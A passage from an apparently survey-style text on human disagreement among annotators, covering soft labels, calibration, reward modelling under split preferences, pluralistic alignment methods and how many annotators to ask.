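Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*, using medical sentences. Workers chose the relation each sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. They all chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus, and workers split between "treats" and "prevents". A majority vote would give each sentence one label and hide that the second is much less clear.

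In these experiments, the pattern of answers stabilized only with 15 to 20 workers per sentence, while most projects had a single annotator for over 90% of their examples. Even medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express them.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their evidence doesn't support this, because the workers disagreed about what a sentence means, and their disagreement doesn't affect whether antibiotics cure typhus.

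Much of the later evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people read one sentence and decide whether a second is true, false or neither, given the first. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) had 50 people rate each pair of sentences on a sliding scale. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings should form a single hump around the right answer. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside, fitted both a single hump and a mixture of humps to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. Most of the 496 usable pairs showed a consensus, but 20% had a second hump with more than a fifth of the weight. People disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

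More context didn't reduce disagreement. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people compared single words to 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should spread the ratings out without creating separate peaks, and the evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with words.

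Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They screened annotators with items on which almost everyone agrees, which let them block careless people without penalising unusual answers to contested items. The new majority label differed from the original for 11%, 25% and 32% of the items in the dataset's three parts.

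The two higher figures are not typical of ordinary data, because Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full collections they came from. Small votes are still unreliable. If 60% of people would choose one of two labels, a vote among five of them picks the other label about 32% of the time.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the subject its current name, *human label variation*, which means plausible differences between annotators' labels, excluding mistakes. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold, and sometimes several labels are correct.

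Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take the most ambitious position in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "an end in itself"). They argue that developers should preserve variation because it reflects the plurality of human values, even where it does not improve a model's performance. Where an institution needs one decision, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do when judges disagree.

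Many of the practical arguments for keeping every annotator's label don't depend on variation having value in itself. A developer who keeps only the majority label can't recover the individual labels, while one who keeps them all can still calculate the majority later. Treating all variation as valuable would be a mistake, since prejudice produces variation too. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

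### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The examples in the table, except the wrong click, come from the studies in this section. The last column lists what might reduce or shift the disagreement.

| Cause | Example | What would change the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An annotator clicks the wrong button | Asking the same person again |
| Unclear instructions | Annotators can't tell when a sentence expresses "cause" and when "side effect" | Redefining the labels |
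| Ambiguous text | "The vehicle" may be the car a journalist drove or that model in general | Rewriting the text |
| Different values or experience | Some annotators want a chatbot to be brief, others want empathy | Asking different people |

Repeated labelling can rule out random mistakes as the cause of a disagreement. In ChaosNLI, experienced annotators were right about 92% of the time on the nearly unanimous items, so 100 labels should contain roughly eight mistakes. One item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise and asks whether the person is "falling to safety". The labels split 50 to 50 between "true" and "neither", far too evenly for mistakes to explain. Another item asks whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music. Here 93 people chose "neither" and seven chose "true", and we can't tell from the count whether those seven made a mistake or a reasonable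 assumption.

Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that many people share, such as the same misreading of an instruction. A developer could rewrite the instructions and see whether the split disappears, but Aroyo and Welty warn that detailed rules can create agreement without making the labels better. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so they would have to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital in a sentence about her leaving it.

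**Written explanations** give more direct evidence. For a dataset called VariErr, four annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained each label, then judged whether every label and explanation was valid, including their own. An annotator who later rejects their own explanation has probably found a mistake, while a label that others accept is more likely to be real variation. Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, required annotators to comment on their decisions about what expressions in Czech texts refer to. In the "vehicle" example, which comes from that study, the comments show that two annotators chose different earlier mentions of the car because one thought "the vehicle" meant the car the journalist had driven and the other thought it meant that model in general. Without the comments, one of the answers might look like a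 mistake.

Patterns across an annotator's work can reveal differences between people that a single item hides. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation. After the researchers removed much of the effect of the item's subject, the program was right about 57% of the time from one explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Random slips can't produce such a stable pattern, though a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions could.

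The same ambiguity affects attempts to remove bad annotators. Aroyo and Welty first exclude the least clear sentences, then look for annotators who consistently disagree with the group and rarely agree with any other individual. This is sensible for labeling medical relations, but in a hate speech task it might also remove the only annotator from a group that the comments insult.

The share of disagreement that comes from error seems to depend heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. Nedoluzhko and colleagues cite the opposite result for a large dataset of labels for what expressions refer to. In a sample that experts checked, only about 9% of the expressions were truly ambiguous, and the researchers attributed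 the remaining disagreement to errors and limits of the labelling scheme and software.

### Soft labels and how to score them

A *soft label* records the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of four people choose "true" and two choose "neither", the soft label is 0.5 for "true", 0.5 for "neither" and 0 for "false". Evaluators can then score a model by how far its predicted shares are from the annotators' shares.

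*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting disagreement between annotators. For unordered labels, the competition used the *Manhattan distance*, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label, or twice the total variation distance. For labels on a scale, it used the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less. One item asks how similar "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. The four annotators answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. Their average is 1.25, which isn't close to any of their answers.

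Earlier editions used *cross-entropy*. Like the total uncertainty discussed above, it adds the entropy of the human shares to the KL divergence. The organisers dropped it because it behaved counterintuitively. For example, a model that predicts a 60:40 split exactly gets a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, while a model that gives 95% to the label everyone chose gets 0.07 bits. The perfect prediction gets the worse score because people disagree about that item.

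Some measures check only whether a model predicts which items people will disagree on. When there are two labels and a share p of annotators choose one of them, the variance is p(1 − p). Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, correlate the model's variances with the human ones and also measure the distance between the shares. They need both measures because a model that predicts 80% where the human share is 20% matches the human variance exactly but gets the majority label wrong.

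### A perfect prediction that looks badly calibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To calculate the usual measure, *expected calibration error*, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and add up, over the groups,

share of all answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|

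*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that calibration error fails as a measure if "correct" means the majority label. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two labels on every item, and a model predicts exactly those shares. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. Its calibration error is therefore |1 − 0.6| = 0.4, even though its predictions match the human split. A model that gave the majority label 100% would have an error of 0, despite giving no probability to the label that 40% of people chose.

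The problem also appears with real labels. On one part of ChaosNLI, Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, with an imaginary model whose predictions exactly match the share of annotators who chose each label.

| Model | Calibration error | Average total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with adjusted temperature | 0.03 | 0.22 |
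| Exact human shares | 0.25 | 0 |

The exact human shares score worst of the three on the usual measure. Adjusting the temperature removed most of RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the human shares, and fewer of them were almost exactly right.

Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between the model's label probabilities and the human shares on each item. They also compare the entropy of the two distributions and check whether both rank the labels in the same order. To find out what score is achievable, they drew 20 of the 100 human votes per item and used them as a prediction. These small groups were far closer to the full set than RoBERTa was, although the comparison slightly favors them because the full set includes their votes.

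Part of the problem comes from the majority vote, not from calibration itself. If "correct" meant the label of one randomly chosen annotator, the model that predicts 60:40 would be right 60% of the time and have a calibration error of 0. But this still only checks averages. If annotators split 80:20 on half the items and 40:60 on the other half, a model that predicts 60:40 for every item would also have an error of 0, even though each prediction differs from the annotators' split by 0.2. Checking each item takes many labels per item, which most datasets don't have.

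### Whether models can predict disagreement

Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. As with opinion surveys, prompting a model to state the share of each label worked much better than sampling its answers. On contested items, where the minority had at least a third of the labels, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In a small sample of conflicting predictions, the reasoning models' predictions were mostly based on everyone applying the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary models' predictions took people's backgrounds into account.

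The claim in the paper's summary that this kind of reasoning makes predictions of disagreement worse is too strong. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. The test on contested items also favors guesses near 50%, because every share there lies between one third and two thirds, so a guess of 50% is never off by more than about 0.17. Each kind of language model had a larger average error than that on all five sets of contested items. The models weren't told that the items were contested, but a model could do better on this test just by making less decisive predictions.

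Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels beat the best language models on four of the five contested sets. Human labels were also useful in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe. The table compares the best result for each task with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower numbers are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

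| Task | Annotators | Error in shares, best (baseline) | Error in individual labels, best (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Similar questions | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Language inference | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

The biggest improvements came where the same four people labelled every item and explained their answers, and the leading systems used those explanations. For irony, which had 506 annotators, only the winning team predicted individual labels significantly better than the baseline. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system can predict a new annotator's labels.

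The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's label, then combined these predictions to estimate the share of annotators choosing each label. Adding an annotator's earlier labels as input improved the winning system a lot, while adding demographic details barely helped. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful, but earlier labels seem to predict an annotator's choices better than demographics do.

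Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested four newer but fairly small language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,000 Reddit comments with 28 possible labels. They drew 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the share of answers for each label with the human shares, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for no overlap. The divergence was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four models, and 0.30 for a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The models' entropy correlated only weakly with people's (0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa), so it did not reliably predict which comments people would disagree about. The models did best on emotions that people tend to name openly, such as gratitude and love.

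These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because each comment had only three to five annotators. Suppose five emotions are equally common among people in general, but a comment's three annotators choose three different ones. A model that predicted the general distribution exactly would still have a divergence of 0.24 from the annotators' choices. The study also relied on sampling, which Ni and colleagues found to be the weaker method. Inoshita and colleagues note that randomness in sampling is not the same as differences between people. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554.

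### From labels to free text

Annotators and writers both interpret what they read, so disagreement about labels can be a sign that writing will vary too. If half of readers think the person with the parachute is falling to safety, people who continue the story will probably describe different scenes. The method of comparing one group of people with another also applies to writing.

Counting answers is harder for generated text than for labels. When a hundred annotators choose among three labels, a model can match the share who chose each one, but a hundred stories will all differ, so someone has to group them before counting. Calibration is also harder, because even a good story has a very low probability.

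A fixed list also doesn't capture answers that aren't on it. In one experiment by Aroyo and Welty, annotators could choose from 16 medical relations, "none" and "other". They chose "other" most often, which showed that the list didn't suit the sentences. Even a suitable list doesn't record people's reasons, since two annotators can choose "neither" because they noticed different things. Chen and colleagues used such cases to train models to imitate particular annotators. For the inference task, they paired explanations by people who had chosen the same label, so the model had to learn from how each person explained the choice. This made its explanations easier to attribute to the person it was imitating.

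Free text therefore contains information about people that labels leave out, but that information only shows across many texts. A single text may mostly reflect its topic, so a test of whether a generator can write like a particular person should probably compare many texts from the generator with many by that person.

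## Judging generated text when annotators disagree

Suppose annotators rate two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5. Everyone gives answer A a 3, while half give answer B a 5 and half give it a 1. Both answers average 3, so they look equally mediocre in a table of average scores, although nobody thinks B is mediocre. If the prompt is a request for a joke, B may well be the better answer, since half the annotators love it. If it is a question about how much of a medicine to take, the annotators who gave B a 1 may have noticed a dangerous dose.

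### What a single reward does with a split vote

A reward model gives each answer one number. If a developer trains it on ratings, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which is 3 for both answers. Developers more often collect comparisons and fit the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the rewards r determine how likely an annotator is to prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

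When annotators split evenly between A and B, the best fit gives both the same reward. Two answers that nobody could tell apart would also get equal rewards.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the case with more answers. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the rewards rank answers by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers the answer to one of the others and corresponds to a well-known voting rule. The rewards give this ranking because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted chance.

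An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose the annotators also compare A and B with an answer C, which everyone rates the same.

| Everyone's rating of C | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The reward model ranks A above B if C is poor and below B if C is good, even though the annotators' opinions of A and B are the same in both cases.

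Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 to the 20% who could get it and nothing to the rest, while other information is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information has the higher average value (2 against 1), but 80% of students prefer the other information, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out. They prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. Under fairly mild conditions, the order learned from comparisons does match the order of the averages if people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. The example clearly violates that condition, because students differ on the value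 of the grant information but agree on the value of the other information.

Giving less weight to strong feelings isn't always bad, since a system that caters to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can vote against B in every comparison, even when they think the other option is worse than B.

### Learning the spread or protecting the worst-off group

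Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of values for each answer instead of one number. Comparisons contain some information about this range. For example, A wins every comparison against an answer that everyone rates 2 and none against an answer that everyone rates 4, while B wins half its comparisons against each.

The idea was tested on data in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without the model being told which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and used the bottom 1% of that range, did so 13.4% of the time. When the same model used the average instead, the figure was 32.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. With that rule,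 the model was slightly less accurate than the standard one at recognising the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts (66.2% against 68.2%). The rule would also choose A over B, which is sensible for medicine but not for jokes.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from groups of people with different preferences. They prove that a generator trained on a single reward falls short of what a group could get from a generator trained for that group alone. Their lower limit on the shortfall rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data gets smaller. They call this an impossibility result, but if two groups want opposite things, no single generator can be ideal for both, whatever its reward. Their alternative is to maximise

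lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The method has two stages:

1. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups settle.
2. In each round of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the generator to raise it.

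Chakraborty and colleagues tested a single reward model and their own method, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the single reward model predicted one group's choices with 0.704 accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often the smaller group's simulated annotators preferred the trained generator to the original 7-billion-parameter model, for three pairs of groups.

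| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

Balancing the data achieved about half to four fifths of MaxMin's gain without a new training method. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Real people are also much harder to sort into two groups than GPT-4 with two sets of instructions.

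A drawback of MaxMin is that a very small group can determine the result. If 99% of people rate an answer 5 and a group of 1% rates it 1, MaxMin ranks it below an answer that everyone rates 3. Someone therefore has to decide which groups count and how small they may be. MaxMin can also allow variety, because it applies to each group's average over many answers. Suppose one answer gets a 5 from one group and a 2 from the other, and a second answer gets the reverse. A generator that gives each answer half the time averages 3.5 with both groups, while one that always gives the same answer averages only 2 with one of them.

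### How well automatic scores track people

Reward models and LLM judges often stand in for human annotators, so it matters whether they can detect when annotators disagree. The other half of *Artificial Hivemind*, the study of how similar models' answers are, tests this. For 50 open-ended prompts, Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers. Each item had 25 annotators, whereas preference datasets often have only about three. The researchers then compared the human averages with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. A language model's score for an answer was the probability it assigned to that answer.

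All three kinds of score correlated less with the human averages when the answers were similar in quality or the annotators disagreed. This matters because preference training amplifies small differences in reward, so it may nearly eliminate one of two answers that people like equally.

But part of the drop would occur even with a perfect judge. Leaving out the best and worst answers shrinks the real differences, while the random error in the human averages stays the same. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 25 has a standard error of 0.2, which is large when the answers differ by only 0.3. Selecting answers with widely spread ratings has a similar effect, because their averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale. The smallest set of disputed answers also had only about 15 answers. Comparing one group of 25 people with another on the same answers would show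 how much of the drop comes from the models.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why people prefer different answers, using two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one feeling strongly, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The table shows the most common causes in samples the researchers checked by hand; one disagreement can have several causes.

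| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Most of these disagreements are about style. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a question on gold and silver necklaces was better answered in 356 words or 53. Training a generator on the majority vote would teach it to use one length for everyone.

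Standard reward models were no better than chance at recognising disputed pairs. If a small gap between two rewards signals disagreement, a randomly chosen disputed pair should usually have a smaller gap than an undisputed one. This was true only 40 to 49% of the time. Reward models that predict a range of values did better, at up to 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, but they are still too unreliable for decisions about single prompts.

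LLM judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, so it was somewhat more hesitant there. The judge also had consistent preferences about what an assistant should do with a difficult request:

- When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%.
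- Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time. A plain statement that the assistant could not help lost 71% of the time.
- For prompts with several possible readings, answers that covered several of them averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

The last comparison doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because clarifying questions can annoy people and Zhang and colleagues don't report human ratings of the same answers. But a developer who tunes an assistant to score well with this judge will teach it to guess or survey the possibilities, even when one short question would serve the user better.

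Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Removing such prompts makes the overall score fairer, but the benchmark then no longer tests the cases where representing several answers matters most. Reporting results on these prompts separately would keep that information.

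### Keeping annotators separate

The share of annotators who disagree doesn't show who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for classifying online comments that keeps track of who disagrees. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. Whoever sets up the classifier chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that make-up, predicts their labels, and combines the results into a verdict. It also shows how each predicted juror voted.

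In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset, which changed 14% of the classifications. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

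For answer B, a jury could show whether the people who gave it a 1 were mostly nurses or mostly people who dislike puns, and a developer would treat those two cases very differently. But the jurors are predictions, so if the data include only three people from some group, every juror from that group will be modelled on those three. Choosing the jury is also a value judgement, though at least other people can see the choice and argue with it.

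Such methods need data that record each person's judgements. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses three projects that take account of differences between people. DICES treats disagreement about the safety of conversations as a signal. PRISM collects individual feedback on language models from a wide range of people. The project behind the Community Alignment dataset compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied much less among the models than among the people. This limits what a preference dataset can record, because annotators can't vote for their own view if both answers express a different one.

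### How the handling of ratings changes a trained model

Ali and colleagues also ran an experiment on what happens after ratings are collected. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers. At least two raters gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases, although this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree" on a five-point scale.

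In the study, the odds that a man gave a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than a woman's. The study reports this as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did, which makes the difference sound larger than it is.

They then used direct preference optimisation to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

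| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement improves safety, because using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, and an average hides disagreement as much as a majority vote does, so the result is better evidence against majority votes than for keeping ratings separate. The amount of data probably also explains some of the differences. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers, so the method that required full agreement had far fewer examples than the others. With three raters and five options, there is also often no majority.

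The rating scale mattered less. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged them into three categories and 0.198 with two. The two-category version also had less data because it left out all neutral ratings.

The raters' gender and race had a small effect on the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, these results show only that the models differed. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on their own ratings. Agreement within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so none of these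 groups has a single standard that a model could learn.

### Whether other annotators would produce the same ranking

Evaluators often want to know only which system is best. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, measure how much that depends on who happened to do the rating. They rank the systems with all the annotators, rank them again with a random subset, and calculate *Kendall's rank correlation*. Without ties, this is

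(pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six systems form 15 pairs, so if one pair swaps order, the correlation is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. *Ranking stability* is the average of this correlation over many random subsets.

Majority votes can be unstable because one annotator can change an answer's label from wrong to right. STABLEVAL estimates how strict and how reliable each annotator is, then uses this to calculate the probability that an answer is correct, partly correct or wrong. If those probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the answer gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 points, while a majority vote might give it 1.

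STABLEVAL's gains were modest. On MT-Bench, where 65 people judged six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers, the standard deviation of a system's rank across subsets was 0.197, compared with 0.259 for majority votes. With all the annotators, both methods ranked the six systems in the same order. On two datasets with more agreement, every method was perfectly stable, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. On a set of medical summaries with two annotators, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority votes (0.587 against 0.503).

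In simulations with known quality levels, the number of labels per answer mattered more than the method of combining them. Going from three to nine labels cut the error of majority voting by 77%. With three labels, STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority voting, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that its error was consistently smaller.

A more basic problem is that STABLEVAL assumes each answer has one true quality level. If half the annotators consistently love a style that the other half hate, the method must attribute the disagreement to unreliability or bias in some of them. The paper warns that such models can obscure genuine minority views. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an alphabetical ranking of systems would be perfectly stable without measuring their quality.

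### How many annotators to ask, and whom

The right number of annotators per answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To compare the average scores of whole systems, it is usually best to spread the ratings thinly. If annotators rate N answers from a system and n different people rate each one, the variance of the system's average is

variance between answers / N + variance between people / (N × n)

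With a budget of 1,500 ratings, N × n is always 1,500, so the second part doesn't change. The first part is smallest with 1,500 answers and one rating each. This assumes new answers cost nothing and each rating comes from a randomly chosen person.

A single rating can't show whether annotators disagree about an answer. If annotators are evenly split between two ratings, there is a 25% chance that three of them will all give the same one, making the answer look undisputed. With five annotators the chance is about 6%, and with ten it is 0.2%. Detecting a smaller minority takes more annotators. If one person in ten would object to an answer, even a group of 25 has a 7% chance of including no one who objects. A sensible compromise is to collect one or two ratings for most answers and 25 or more for a random sample, which shows how much disagreement is missed with only one or two.

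The choice of annotators should depend on the reference population. A representative sample suits estimating what the public thinks, but 25 representative annotators will include only one or two members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. An evaluator who cares about that group has to recruit extra members and give each less weight in the overall average. Groups that bear the consequences of a mistake, such as the targets of online abuse, have a claim to more representation than their share of the population. When annotators judge facts about drugs or law, their expertise matters more than whether they represent the population.

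It also helps if each person rates many answers. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues rated only five each, which is enough to compare large groups but not to learn what any individual likes. Predicting individual jurors requires more ratings from each of them.

### When disagreement should change the score

Averaging is reasonable when ratings differ mainly because annotators are imprecise, for example in estimating how fluent a translation is. It is also reasonable for comparing systems over many prompts, if the evaluator reports the spread too. Otherwise, the evaluator should decide how to handle the score based on why the annotators disagree.

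A low rating given for a possible harm or factual error should count for more than one vote. If some annotators give the medical version of B a 1 because they think the dose is dangerous, the evaluator should check the dose. If they are right, the answer fails, however many people liked it. When nobody can check in time, scoring answers by their lowest plausible rating is a good, cautious substitute.

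A text shouldn't score lower because annotators disagree about taste. A divisive joke isn't worse than one that everybody finds tolerable, and penalising disagreement would push a generator towards inoffensive, average prose. Disagreement about length and format shouldn't lower a score either, and it is more useful to let users choose those for themselves.

Disputes about when to refuse are harder, since an assistant can't partly comply with a dangerous request. Some developers adopt a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever any reasonable user thinks the assistant should. An evaluator should then judge whether the assistant follows the policy, and debate the policy itself separately.

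When people prefer different answers because they read the prompt differently or hold different values, the evaluator can score a set of answers instead of one. Suppose another answer gets a 1 from the people who gave B a 5 and a 5 from the people who gave B a 1. Both answers average 3, the same as A, but each person rates one of them a 5, so the pair scores 5 if we average each person's best rating. OvertonBench applies a similar idea to single answers. As with coverage, adding answers can never lower a set's score, so only sets of the same size are comparable.
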